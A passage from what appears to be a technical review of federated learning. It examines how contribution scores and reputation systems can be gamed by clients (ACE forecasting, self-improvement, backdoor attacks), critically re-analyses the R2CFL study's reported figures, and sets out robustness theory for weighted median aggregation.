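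Under Krum the ranking nearly reversed, with the random-label client scoring well above the clean one. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum had difficulty selecting the "lesser evil" when almost every client had some bad labels. The scores fit that explanation. Krum selects an update that lies close to another, and noisy clients may have sent short, similar updates because their contradictory labels largely cancelled out. If Krum repeatedly selected an update from one of the two noisiest clients, ADP would have measured each client's similarity to a bad update.

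GTG-Shapley did not show the pattern under any rule. Under federated averaging, its highest score, 0.218, went to the client with 75% noise, and the clean client scored 0.203. Under Krum, all its scores were between 0.194 and 0.208.

An operator who switches rules can therefore rely more on a similarity ranking than on the scores themselves, provided the new rule still produces a good combined update. Averaging the scores into a reputation would not correct the ranking under Krum, because the client with random labels outscored the clean one by 0.024 on average, so its reputation would settle higher.

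## Clients that raise their own score while the model stays accurate

In experiments by Pejo and colleagues, malicious clients degraded their updates, and a similarity score ranked those clients last. A client that wants a larger payment has no reason to do damage. Robust rules screen for updates that lie far from the rest, but a client seeking a high score does best by submitting an update that is near the centre or tests unusually well. Such a client can pass a robust rule and take payment and influence from honest clients while the model stays as accurate as before.

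### ACE: forecasting the shared model

*ACE* (Zhangchen Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024; not the Xu who designed RFFL) introduced the first attack aimed at contribution scores. The malicious client skips most of its training. It uses the last few versions of the shared model, which every client receives, to forecast the next change, and sends that forecast as its own update. Because the shared model reflects everybody's data, a good forecast can score higher than anything the client could learn from its own poor data.

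The attacker needs neither the other clients' updates nor the server's validation set. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's scoring method, but its score still rose when it guessed the wrong method. On CIFAR-10, a forecast took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.10 seconds for honest training.

Xu and colleagues simulated ten clients for 60 rounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The attacker was the client that scored lowest when all ten were honest. The study tested five scoring methods: the per-round Shapley value of Wang and colleagues, leave-one-out, RFFL, CGSV, and CFFL, which measures the accuracy of each client's own model on a validation set. The table gives the attacker's share of the total score on CIFAR-10 under four of these methods. An equal share is 0.100.

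| Scoring method | Equal datasets, honest | Equal datasets, ACE | Unequal datasets, honest | Unequal datasets, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-round Shapley value | 0.092 | 0.151 | −0.024 | 0.137 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.051 | 0.231 | −0.136 | 0.174 |
| CFFL | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.106 |
| RFFL | 0.096 | 0.192 | 0.045 | 0.196 |

With equal datasets, the attacker moved from last place to first under all four methods. Under CFFL, a score increase of only 0.006 was enough, because the clients' scores were close together. With unequal datasets, the attacker came first under RFFL and second under the others. In that case, the attacker was probably the client with the fewest images, 731 out of about 40,000. If the server had paid clients by RFFL score, a client with less than 2% of the data would have received almost 20% of the money.

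The shared model lost little or no accuracy. Its final accuracy rose in 27 of the 45 combinations of scoring method, dataset and data split. The largest fall was 1.4 percentage points and the largest rise was 3.8. The big gains came when clients had no data for some classes, so a forecast based on all clients' updates replaced an update trained on incomplete data. But the forecast contains no new information, so the model would stop learning from data if every client sent one.

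Xu and colleagues also report that six countermeasures failed to detect the attacker: Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold, two further distance-based filters (FABA and Sniper), and random guessing, which serves as a baseline. One client in ten was malicious, and this proportion was available to the server, so a random guess was right 10% of the time. Multi-Krum was right in one round in 60 (1.7%), and FoolsGold was never right. Most of these methods look for outliers, so it makes sense that they did worse than chance.

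These tests used the robust rules only as detectors. Xu and colleagues call the attack independent of the aggregation rule, but all five scoring methods used some form of weighted average. The attack could do more damage if the server trained with Krum, which favours central updates and so might often select the forecast. The server would then discard that round's real training and apply an extrapolation of the model's own past, and ADP would give the forecaster its top score.

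Lengthening the forecast raised the attacker's share further, from 0.192 to 0.207 with equal datasets, which suggests that the tested version of RFFL lacked the original's rescaling.

### Tuning an update to the score

The second half of *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* studies a better-informed attacker. In the self-improvement attack, a client searches for the update that maximises its own score. In the targeted-decrease attack, it searches for an update that lowers a chosen rival's score while keeping the immediate change in the model's loss small.

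Both attacks rest on strong assumptions. The attacker must see every other client's update before sending its own, which could happen if it hosts the server or colludes with the network provider. It must also know the scoring method and have data from the server's validation set. Self-improvement needed the whole validation set, while targeted decrease worked with 1–3% of it. Pejo and colleagues tested both attacks only with federated averaging, so the results do not show how well either would work under a robust aggregation rule.

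The runs had five clients and used two datasets, Adult (a table of personal records) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Self-improvement ran only on Adult because the full validation set took too much memory on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives the average size of the change in the affected client's score over all attacked rounds.

| Attack | Dataset and split | Leave-one-out | GTG-Shapley |
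|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Adult, even | 2,120% | 236% |
| Self-improvement | Adult, uneven | 3,862% | 39% |
| Targeted decrease | Adult, even | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Targeted decrease | Adult, uneven | 263% | 0.9% |
| Targeted decrease | Fashion-MNIST, even | 174% | 965% |
| Targeted decrease | Fashion-MNIST, uneven | 63% | 36% |

The percentage increases are enormous because the starting scores were tiny. With evenly split data, the attacker's leave-one-out score rose by 0.0037 from roughly 0.0002, and its GTG-Shapley score rose by 0.0044 from roughly 0.002. Statistical tests still confirmed the increases in every case but one, a single round under GTG-Shapley with uneven data.

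The evidence for targeted decrease is more mixed. The percentages ignore the direction of the change, so chance alone would produce a small positive figure. On Adult with even data, the leave-one-out result over all rounds had a p-value of 0.83, so there was no detectable effect. The attack worked better with uneven data, because a client with distinctive data is easier to single out. A positive score that falls by more than 100% becomes negative, and a server that excludes clients with negative scores would then exclude an honest client.

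Targeted decrease also hurts the attacker, whose own score fell by more than the rival's in every setting. Repeating it over many rounds made the model's loss diverge, so an operator watching the loss would notice this attack but not self-improvement.

### Whether a better score is an attack

Pejo and colleagues question whether self-improvement should be called an attack. On that view, the client earns its score by sending an update that does better on the measure everyone agreed to. Such an update often lowers the shared model's loss too.

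The argument depends on the validation set being used only for measurement and on the improvement carrying over to fresh data. But the attacker optimises on the validation examples, so a lower loss on them is weak evidence of a better model. Even if the improvement is real, the server is rewarding a client for using data that the server already had and could have trained on itself. A second validation set that no client has seen would show how much of the improvement carries over.

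What counts as cheating depends on what the payment is for. A federation that pays for model quality might accept an update from any source. A federation that pays companies to bring in data they would otherwise keep to themselves gets nothing for its money when a client uses self-improvement or ACE. Payments usually come out of a fixed budget, so honest clients are paid less in either case.

### Trust earned now and spent later

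A rise in score that looks harmless is more dangerous when the server tracks reputation, because the server then gives the client more influence later. Sheikhi and colleagues warn that an attacker might behave well to gain trust and attack later. With ACE, a client can gain that trust without good data and with almost no computation.

Suppose a server sets each client's reputation to a running average of its share of the score, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and excludes any client whose reputation is below 0.05, half of an equal share among ten clients. Under RFFL with unequal datasets, the reputation of the attacker in the table would settle at 0.045 if it trained honestly, and the server would exclude it. With ACE, its reputation would settle at 0.196. If it then attacked and scored zero in every round, its reputation would take 13 rounds to fall below the limit. At the start of the attack, it would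 have almost twice the weight of an average client. The R2CFL study measured the effect of such delayed attacks.

A high reputation helps an attacker only where the server uses reputation. An unweighted median ignores it, so a long record of high scores does not weaken the median's protection. If reputation also decides which clients may take part, however, the record does help, because accomplices could displace honest clients before the server computes the median.

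One precaution is to limit how much trust a client can build up. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), each client's reputation starts at the maximum of 1 and affects how likely the server is to select that client. After a round in which the model's error jumps, the server multiplies every participant's reputation by a factor below 1. After a good round, it multiplies by a factor slightly above 1, up to the maximum. With factors of 0.5 and 1.05, for example, a client needs 15 good rounds to recover from one bad round.

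Under this scheme a client gains nothing from an inflated record, because its reputation cannot rise above its starting value. However, newcomers have full trust from the first round, and honest clients lose reputation whenever they share a round with an attacker. The scheme would also fail to penalise ACE, which does not cause a sudden rise in error.

### Letting the other clients decide the score

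Some scoring schemes ask clients to measure and report their own contributions, which gives them an incentive to lie. In *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (2026), Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues propose a score called Everybody-Else, which calculates each client's contribution only from measurements that the others report. A client therefore cannot directly raise its own score, but it can lower its rivals' scores by under-reporting their contributions. In a test with six clients, one client's reports accounted for 13% to 31% of another's score.

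A client can also raise its share by under-reporting, because the scheme rescales the scores to a fixed total. If six equal clients report honestly, each gets 16.7%. If one of them reports zero, the others' scores shrink and its own share rises to 20%. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest taking the median of the reports instead of the sum, which would reduce the effect of a single false report. They assume that clients train honestly and do not collude, so their guarantee does not cover ACE or self-improvement. The score can also reward a client that contributes nothing, as in their three-client example, where such a client receives a quarter of the total.

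A different proposal needs no measurements of model quality at all. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, pay clients for agreeing with one another. The server reduces every parameter in an update to its sign, plus or minus, and compares randomly paired clients. If $r_i[k]$ is the sign that client $i$ sent for parameter $k$, its payment for that parameter when paired with client $j$ is

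$$\mathbf 1\{r_i[k]=r_j[k]\}-\mathbf 1\{r_i[p]=r_j[q]\},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the signs match and 0 otherwise, and $p$ and $q$ are two different parameters drawn at random. The second term subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, so a client that sends plus everywhere earns nothing on average. Another version compares the labels that clients' models predict on public data.

An older scheme, correlated agreement, paid for any consistent relation between reports, so a client that reversed every sign still received full pay. It also required the server to estimate the relation from all the clients' reports. The new scheme is "knowledge-free" because it pays only for matches and skips that estimate. If honest clients get a sign wrong with probability $\alpha$, and a fraction $\lambda$ of clients reverse theirs, an honest client earns on average

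$$(1-2\lambda)\Big[\tfrac12-2\alpha(1-\alpha)\Big].$$

This is positive as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious and honest signs are right more than half the time. The proof also assumes that clients' errors are independent. Their data must also overlap. If one client has only cat data and another only dog data, agreement between them carries no information and both earn nothing.

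Witt and colleagues tested the scheme by fine-tuning language models for general text, finance, medicine and code, with data split evenly among clients. Honest clients earned about 0.21 to 0.45, clients that sent zeros or noise earned nothing, and those that reversed their signs lost 0.37 to 0.46. The differences were smaller when the data was split unevenly. On MNIST, with a very uneven split among five clients, honest clients earned 0.039 and clients that deviated lost the same amount.

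The scheme probably would not stop ACE. In the tests, a client that re-sent its own update from two rounds earlier still earned something, though less than an honest one. ACE forecasts the combined update, which contains less noise than any single client's. By the same reasoning as above, clients with error rates $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$ earn $\tfrac12(1-2\alpha_i)(1-2\alpha_j)$. Two honest clients that are wrong 30% of the time earn 0.08 each, while a forecaster that is wrong 10% of the time would earn 0.16 when paired with one of them. The proof of truthfulness does not rule this out, because it assumes that a client making no effort learns nothing about the right answer.

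Given the same updates, these payments would be identical under any aggregation rule, because the server compares clients only with one another. The scores would make poor weights for an average without clipping, because a client could multiply its update by a thousand without changing any sign, and therefore without changing its score. Witt and colleagues used the scores only for payment and trained with federated averaging. They leave attacks with many false identities to future work, though such attacks matter here because the method relies on most accounts being honest.

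## One reputation formula attached to seven defences: the R2CFL study

Most of the reputation systems so far score clients in a way that suits one aggregation rule. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) attached a single reputation formula to seven defences. The formula needs little more than a list of the clients a defence accepted. Their framework, R2CFL, is meant for open platforms where strangers sign up for training tasks and the operator selects them by reputation. An attacker on such a platform could earn trust and attack later, so the study includes attacks that start late in training.

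### Acceptance, distance and a moving average

In each round, a client gets $a_i = 1$ if the defence accepts its update and $a_i = 0$ if not. It also gets a soft score, which depends on how far its update lies from the others. If $d_i$ is that distance, the soft score is

$$c_i = \sigma\left(-\frac{d_i - \mathrm{median}(d)}{\tau\,\mathrm{MAD}(d)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot inflate, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the score reacts. A client at the median distance scores 0.5, and clients closer to the rest score more. The soft score means that an honest client that narrowly misses the cut loses less than an extreme outlier. The server combines the two signals into the client's score for the round,

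$$s_i = \alpha c_i + (1-\alpha)a_i,$$

and adds it to a running average $R_i$, which starts at 0.5 and keeps a share $\beta$ of its old value each round. The formula needs no validation set. Bouchiha and Blanc recommend an $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 0.75 and start from $\beta = 0.95$.

When a task ends, the server merges this score into a long-term reputation that falls faster than it rises. The more tasks a client has completed, the more its old reputation counts. A newcomer's first task therefore determines its reputation almost entirely, so a client with a bad record could gain by registering again as a new client. The reported experiments cover only the reputation within a single task.

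### How R2-NNM uses the reputation

With six of the defences, reputation has no effect on the aggregation. The seventh, R2-NNM, is Bouchiha and Blanc's own. It extends nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which makes honest updates from uneven data more alike before the server filters them. The server replaces each update by an average of itself and its $k$ nearest neighbours, then runs Multi-Krum on the mixed updates. NNM weights the members of each group equally, while R2-NNM gives member $j$ of group $G$ the weight

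$$w_j = \frac{1-\gamma}{k+1} + \gamma\,\frac{R_j}{\sum_{l \in G} R_l}.$$

Suppose $k = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and a group contains five clients with reputation 0.8 and one with 0.09. The last client's weight is 9.4%, compared with 16.7% under equal weights. Its influence never disappears, because half of the weight doesn't depend on reputation. The server also chooses neighbours by distance alone, so an enormous update would be too far from the others to be chosen. An attacker therefore can't make up for a low weight by sending one, as it could in a plain weighted average.

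Multi-Krum then accepts or rejects each client based on its mixed update, which changes the client's reputation and its weight in the next round. Rejecting a client removes only that client's own mix, so its original update may still be part of its neighbours' mixes.

The published formula for $\gamma$, $\gamma = \kappa t / T$, where $T$ is the length of a warm-up period, omits an upper limit. With the recommended values $\kappa = 0.5$ and $T = 25$, $\gamma$ passes 1 after round 50, and clients with low reputations could then get negative weights. The software presumably caps $\gamma$. The cap also affects how long reputations last, because $\beta = 0.95(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma$ is capped at 0.5, $\beta$ falls to 0.475 and more than half of the old reputation disappears every round.

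### Seven defences and three attacks

Bouchiha and Blanc trained image classifiers with 20 clients, six of them malicious. They used FashionMNIST, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10, with both even and uneven splits of the data across clients. Training lasted 200 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 100 on the other two.

Three of the defences rely on Multi-Krum: Multi-Krum itself, NNM and R2-NNM. AutoDFL, which Dif, Bouchiha and colleagues proposed earlier, tests each update on validation data and keeps those that improve the model most. SSMTD compares each update with a reference model, combines the result with a statistical model of the client's past behaviour, and rejects every client below the median.

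*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) groups updates by direction and keeps only a cluster that contains more than half of the clients. The server then clips the accepted updates and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that remains. *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) looks for signs in the last layer of the network that a client trained mainly on a few labels, and it also clips the updates that pass its filter.

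Under optimised model poisoning (OMP), the attackers search for a harmful update that still looks ordinary, and they attack in every round. The other two attacks plant backdoors. Neurotoxin hides the backdoor in parameters that honest training hardly changes, and A3FL adjusts the trigger along with the model. In the main tests of both backdoor attacks, the attackers behaved honestly until round 60 and stopped attacking after round 80.

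The table shows the results for A3FL on FashionMNIST with uneven data. The detection rate is the share of malicious updates that the defence rejected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest updates it rejected.

| Defence | Detection rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Reputation, honest | Reputation, malicious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 96.0 | 25.6 | 0.796 | 0.092 | 0.704 |
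| FLAME | 96.3 | 41.4 | 0.684 | 0.081 | 0.603 |
| DeepSight | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.973 | 0.760 | 0.214 |
| NNM | 96.0 | 25.6 | 0.805 | 0.089 | 0.716 |
| AutoDFL | 49.2 | 28.7 | 0.773 | 0.419 | 0.354 |
| SSMTD | 96.8 | 46.9 | 0.650 | 0.085 | 0.566 |
| R2-NNM | 96.2 | 25.5 | 0.818 | 0.096 | 0.722 |

The formula works unmodified with all seven defences, but each defence's mistakes carry over into the reputations. AutoDFL missed half of the malicious updates, so attackers kept a reputation of 0.419, more than four times their reputation under Multi-Krum. FLAME and SSMTD caught nearly every attacker but also rejected over 40% of honest updates, which lowered the reputations of honest clients. The gaps on GTSRB and CIFAR-10 were within 0.04 of these.

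AutoDFL judges updates largely by accuracy, which is a weak signal of a backdoor. On GTSRB with even data, it detected only 18.3% of the malicious updates under Neurotoxin, less than the 30% expected from rejecting six of the 20 clients at random. But it detected at least 85% of the malicious updates on every dataset under OMP, which damages ordinary accuracy.

### A defence that stops an attack without rejecting anyone

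DeepSight rejected no clients in any of the 18 combinations of dataset, attack and data split. Bouchiha and Blanc call this a failure to detect malicious clients, which it is for a reputation layer. But it does not prove that DeepSight let the backdoors through, because its filter targets only strongly trained backdoors. Rieger and colleagues rely on clipping and averaging with honest updates to handle weaker ones.

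The number of labels may help explain the result. DeepSight counts the labels for which a client's last-layer update is large compared with that client's largest. It flags a client if this count is less than half the median across clients. If the median client has six such labels out of ten, an attacker needs only three to pass. In a text model with 50,000 possible next words, a client that concentrates on a few of them is much easier to spot. But DeepSight also caught none of the OMP attackers, and it raised no false alarms even with uneven data, so the filter may have been inactive in these runs.

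FLAME raises the same problem in a milder form. Nguyen and colleagues designed its filter to remove high-impact updates "rather than all malicious models", and rely on clipping and noise to neutralise the rest. An attacker whose update the server accepts and then neutralises does not damage the model but earns reputation as an honest client would. On a platform that selects clients by reputation, the attacker could use that reputation in a later task with a weaker defence.

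### How much of the agreement is built in

Bouchiha and Blanc conclude that the reputations closely reflect how well each defence detects attackers. However, they simulated these reputations after the training runs, using each defence's measured detection and false-alarm rates, rather than taking them from the runs themselves. In each simulated round, an honest client was accepted with a probability of one minus the false-alarm rate, and an attacker with a probability of one minus the detection rate. A running average of such draws has to settle near the acceptance probability, so the simulated reputations were bound to reflect the measured rates.

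The soft scores also seem to have been fixed in advance. DeepSight accepted every client, so its gap of 0.214 can only come from the soft scores. Its honest clients had an average reputation of 0.973, which requires an average soft score of nearly 0.9 or more for any value of $\alpha$. The published formula cannot give the 14 honest clients an average above 0.86. Ten of the 20 clients lie at or beyond the median distance and score at most 0.5, and at least four of those ten are honest because there are only six attackers.

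The reported reputations fit a simpler assumption, in which $\alpha$ is about 0.3, every honest client has a soft score of about 0.92 and every attacker has one of about 0.2. The gap is then

$$0.21 + 0.7 \times (\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}),$$

which matches all seven gaps in the table to within 0.02. A further test points the same way. With $\alpha = 1$, when only the soft score counts, the gap was 0.711 or 0.712 on both GTSRB and FashionMNIST, with even and uneven data alike. Real distances between updates would hardly agree so well across two datasets.

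By this formula, R2-NNM should lead Multi-Krum by only about 0.002 in the table, because their detection and false-alarm rates are almost the same, but the reported lead is 0.018. Honest reputations varied by about 0.05 between clients, so the average of 14 clients could easily be off by 0.01 or more. The lead is therefore no evidence that R2-NNM produces better reputations.

The simulation also hides unfairness to particular clients, because it gives every honest client the same chance of rejection. A real filter tends to reject the same unusual clients repeatedly, as Multi-Krum did with the holders of rare digits in the FedSV experiments. Under the assumptions above, an honest client that Multi-Krum rejected in every round would end with a reputation of at most 0.28, and only 0.06 if its update also lay as far out as an attacker's. The average reputation of honest clients could still be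 high.

### What reputation adds to detection

The comparison between R2-NNM and NNM comes from actual training and isolates the effect of reputation on the mixing. That effect was small. Across all 18 combinations, their detection rates differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. R2-NNM's false-alarm rate was the same or slightly lower in most cases, and the largest improvement was 2.1 points (22.2% against 24.3%, under A3FL on CIFAR-10 with even data).

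Under A3FL on GTSRB with uneven data, R2-NNM detected fewer malicious updates when reputation had more influence: 97% with $\kappa = 0.5$ and 92% with $\kappa = 1$, both after a warm-up of 25 rounds. The backdoor's success rate hardly changed, at 4.1% and 4.3%. The loss is small, but it suggests that part of R2-NNM's protection comes from limiting how much reputation counts.

The number of clients affected detection more than reputation did. When Bouchiha and Blanc increased the number of clients from 20 to 100 while mixing each update with five neighbours, detection fell from 97% to 85% under NNM and from 96% to 86% under R2-NNM. R2-NNM took 2.3 seconds to combine the updates of 200 clients, compared with 97 seconds for AutoDFL, which has to test every update. R2-NNM was also faster than NNM (13.8 seconds), but Bouchiha and Blanc attribute this to more efficient code.

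### False-alarm rates that look impossible

According to the description of the experiments, Multi-Krum, NNM and AutoDFL accept 13 clients per round. With 14 honest clients, they must reject at least one honest client each round, so their false-alarm rate must be at least 7.1%. But the reported rate for both NNM and AutoDFL is 0.3% under OMP on FashionMNIST.

The appendices do not mention a different setting, but the rates themselves show how many clients each defence accepted. OMP attackers are active in every round, so the average number is

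$$20 - 6 \times (\text{detection rate}) - 14 \times (\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

| Defence | Detection rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Clients accepted per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 99.5 | 14.4 | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 99.5 | 20.6 | 11.1 |
| NNM | 99.3 | 0.3 | 14.0 |
| AutoDFL | 99.3 | 0.3 | 14.0 |
| SSMTD | 99.5 | 28.8 | 10.0 |
| R2-NNM | 99.5 | 0.2 | 14.0 |

The table uses the results for FashionMNIST with even data. NNM, AutoDFL and R2-NNM evidently accepted 14 clients, the same as the number of honest ones, so a rate near zero is possible. An operator would need to know how many attackers there were to choose that number. FLAME's result fits its design, since a cluster of more than half of the 20 clients has at least 11 members. SSMTD rejects half of the clients, so it must reject at least four honest ones.

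Multi-Krum accepted only 12, which accounts for its higher false-alarm rate. On GTSRB with uneven data, the same calculation gives 14 for Multi-Krum as well, and its false-alarm rate was 0.3%, against 0.1% for NNM and R2-NNM. Most of NNM's apparent advantage under OMP therefore comes from a different setting rather than from the mixing.

The same arithmetic explains why false alarms were much more common under the backdoor attacks. The attackers were active in 21 of 100 rounds, and the reported rates fit only if their updates counted as honest in the other 79. There were then $79 \times 20 + 21 \times 14 = 1{,}874$ honest updates. A defence that rejects six clients per round rejects 600 in total, of which at most 126 can be malicious, so its false-alarm rate is at least 25.3%. Multi-Krum's rate of 25.6% is close to that minimum. The rate is high because the defence rejects six clients every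 round, though most rounds have no active attacker, so it is little indication of how hard A3FL is to detect.

### Attacks that start late

In a separate test on FashionMNIST with uneven data, the A3FL attackers started in round 0, 30 or 60. The three defences tested caught 98–99% of malicious updates in every case, and accuracy stayed between 89.3% and 90.0%. Only the false-alarm rate changed much. The last column shows the false-alarm rate a defence would have if it always rejected seven clients, including every attacker, and the attack lasted until round 100.

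| Attack starts in round | Multi-Krum (%) | NNM (%) | R2-NNM (%) | Seven rejections per round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 18 | 7 | 7 | 17.7 |
| 60 | 26 | 13 | 13 | 26.1 |

Bouchiha and Blanc attribute the increase to attackers having more time to blend in with honest clients. The quota accounts for Multi-Krum's figures almost exactly without any blending, because when the attack starts later, there are more rounds in which all seven rejected clients are honest.

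NNM and R2-NNM rejected fewer clients in the quiet rounds, about four instead of seven, and R2-NNM did the same in a run without attackers. The published procedure does not explain this, because it selects 13 of 20 mixed updates and so should reject seven. Clients with the same neighbours receive identical mixes, so the software may accept more than 13 when scores tie. NNM shows the same benefit without using reputation.

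Bouchiha and Blanc also write that R2-NNM suppressed the backdoor best at every starting time, and that its lead grew as the attack came later. But their results show attack success between 9.6% and 9.8% for all three defences, with NNM and R2-NNM tied at 9.6% for the latest start. A model without a backdoor would also show a rate near 10% if the test included pictures that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, one of ten, so all three defences probably stopped the attack completely.

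These runs show that the filters still work after a long quiet period, but not how quickly an attacker loses the trust it has earned, because the reputations in the first table come from a simulation in which the attackers misbehave throughout. Under the fitted assumptions, with $\beta = 0.95$, an attacker that behaved honestly until round 60 would have a reputation of about 0.77, which would take about ten rounds of attack to fall below 0.5. If the attacker stopped after round 80, its reputation would recover to about 0.6 by round 100, compared with below 0.1 in the simulation. If $\beta$ were 0.475 instead, its reputation would drop below 0.5 after a single round of attack, but would also recover almost at once.

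### Rules that do not accept or reject clients

The formula needs a defence that divides clients into accepted and rejected. Neither the median nor the geometric median does this, because the median chooses a value for each parameter separately and the geometric median is influenced by every update.

An operator could create a substitute. Under a trimmed mean, for example, the server could count how many of each client's values it keeps, much as Chu and colleagues do. The operator could also set $\alpha = 1$ and use only the distances between updates, which can be computed under any rule. The reputation would then not depend on how the rule treated each update, but it would penalise honest clients with unusual data even when the rule had made good use of their updates.

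Plain Krum produces a list, but it is nearly useless because Krum accepts one client and rejects 19. Even if it never selects an attacker, each honest client is accepted in only one round out of 14 on average. With $\alpha = 0.3$, acceptance would then add only 0.05 to the gap between honest and malicious clients, compared with about 0.5 under Multi-Krum.

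## When a robust rule can accept reputation weights: the mathematical condition

The R2CFL study mostly kept reputation out of the aggregation. A server could instead build reputation into a robust rule, for example by counting a trusted client as several clients when it takes the median. Dahan and Levy (2025) proved in *Weight for Robustness* that weighted versions of the median and the geometric median remain robust as long as malicious clients hold less than half of the total weight. Their weights are not reputations, which limits what the theorem guarantees for a reputation system.

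### What a robustness coefficient promises

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines an aggregation rule $F$ as $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any updates and any choice of $n-f$ honest clients, its squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of those clients' updates. Bareilles and colleagues measure robustness by the ratio $\kappa^*$, which is the smallest $\kappa$ that satisfies this bound.

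No finite $\kappa$ works for plain averaging. The same is true of the reputation-weighted average that Younesi and colleagues use, even with clipping. If all honest clients send the same update, their variance is zero, so the definition allows no error, but clipped malicious updates still move the average.

Allouah and colleagues also worked out what $\kappa$ means for a whole training run. Suppose each honest client sends the exact gradient of its loss in every round. After $T$ rounds, the server can pick a model for which

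$$\lVert\nabla \ell_H\rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,\Delta}{T}.$$

Here $\ell_H$ is the honest clients' average loss, $G^2$ bounds how much their gradients differ, $L$ bounds how quickly a gradient can change, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Training shrinks the second term but not the first. If honest clients all have the same gradient, $G$ is zero and the attackers have no effect. With uneven data, no method can guarantee an error of a lower order than $(f/n)\,G^2$.

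A gradient near zero means the loss has levelled off, which doesn't guarantee an accurate model. The bound also limits only the size of the error, so an attacker can still choose its direction and could use it to plant a backdoor.

### Add-ons that work with any robust rule

Three methods improve a robust rule without depending on which rule it is, since their proofs use only the rule's coefficient. For example, suppose six honest clients send 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, which average 1.0, and four malicious clients send −1. The median of all ten values is 0.55.

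Bucketing puts the clients into random groups, averages each group and passes the averages to the aggregation rule. Averaging makes honest inputs more alike, but one malicious client corrupts its group's average. If the server puts the ten clients into pairs, the median of the five averages can range from −0.15 to 1.0, depending on the pairing.

Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), the method that R2-NNM extends, comes from Allouah and colleagues. They mix each update with its $n-f-1$ nearest neighbours, which makes groups of six in the example. Every honest update becomes 1.0. Each malicious client has only three accomplices, so its group of six must include two honest updates, and its mix is −0.48. The median of the mixed updates is 1.0. If the rule has coefficient $\kappa$, then with NNM it has at most

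$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

The table gives the proven upper limits on the coefficient. The formula for NNM can improve a limit only if fewer than one client in nine is malicious, and it never improves the limit for the trimmed mean in these two cases.

| Rule | 10 clients, 4 malicious | Same, with NNM | 100 clients, 5 malicious | Same, with NNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median or geometric median | 36 | 197 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
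| Krum | 18 | 101 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 36 | 197 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

NNM did much better in experiments than these limits suggest. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with very uneven data and four malicious clients among 17, too many for the formula to show any benefit. They ran five attacks against each rule, and the next table gives accuracy under the attack that hurt each combination most. Without attackers, accuracy was 98.0%.

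| Rule | Alone (%) | With bucketing (%) | With NNM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

These figures are the highest accuracy at any point in 800 steps, so they overstate how well every method performs. Still, NNM's advantage is large and holds for all four rules. Bucketing made the geometric median worse.

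The third add-on works after the rule instead of before it. Dahan and Levy (2024), in *Fault Tolerant ML*, proposed the centred trimmed meta-aggregator (CTMA), which uses the rule's output as an anchor and averages the $n-f$ updates closest to it. In the example, the median's 0.55 is a poor estimate, but the six updates closest to it are the honest ones, so CTMA returns their average, 1.0. If a share $\delta$ of clients is malicious and the original rule has constant $c$, CTMA's constant is at most $16\delta(1+c)$.

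CTMA also needs less computation than NNM. With 200 clients, it computes 200 distances, while NNM compares 19,900 pairs. In tests with evenly split data, CTMA often matched NNM and bucketing. It did worse against strong versions of ALIE, whose updates are too close to the honest ones to identify by their distance from an anchor.

### Counting weight instead of clients

Dahan and Levy needed weights for asynchronous training, in which the server combines the latest updates from all clients and changes the model whenever one client finishes. Fast clients report more often. Each client builds its update from all its earlier gradients, so an update from a client that has reported many times contains less random error. The server therefore weights each client by the number of updates it has sent.

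Write $R_i$ for the weight of client $i$, whether it is a count or a reputation, and $H$ for the set of honest clients. The number of malicious clients no longer matters by itself. What matters is their share of the total weight,

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_{i\notin H}R_i}{\sum_i R_i}.$$

The target changes too, from the honest clients' plain average to their weighted average, $\bar u_H=\sum_{i\in H}R_iu_i\,/\sum_{i\in H}R_i$. A rule is $(c_\lambda,\lambda)$-weighted robust if

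$$\mathbb E\,\lVert F-\bar u_H\rVert^2\le c_\lambda\,\rho^2 ,$$

where $\rho^2$ limits the weighted average of honest clients' squared distances from $\bar u_H$. With equal weights this is close to the definition of Allouah and colleagues, except that it concerns the expected error of random updates.

The weighted geometric median is the point $z$ that minimises $\sum_i R_i\lVert z-u_i\rVert$. For the weighted coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter and adds up their weights, starting from the lowest value. It takes the first value at which the sum passes half of the total weight. If the sum hits exactly half, the server averages that value and the next.

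Both rules have the same constant:

$$c_\lambda=\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda}\Big)^2=\Big(\frac{W_H}{W_H-W_M}\Big)^2 ,$$

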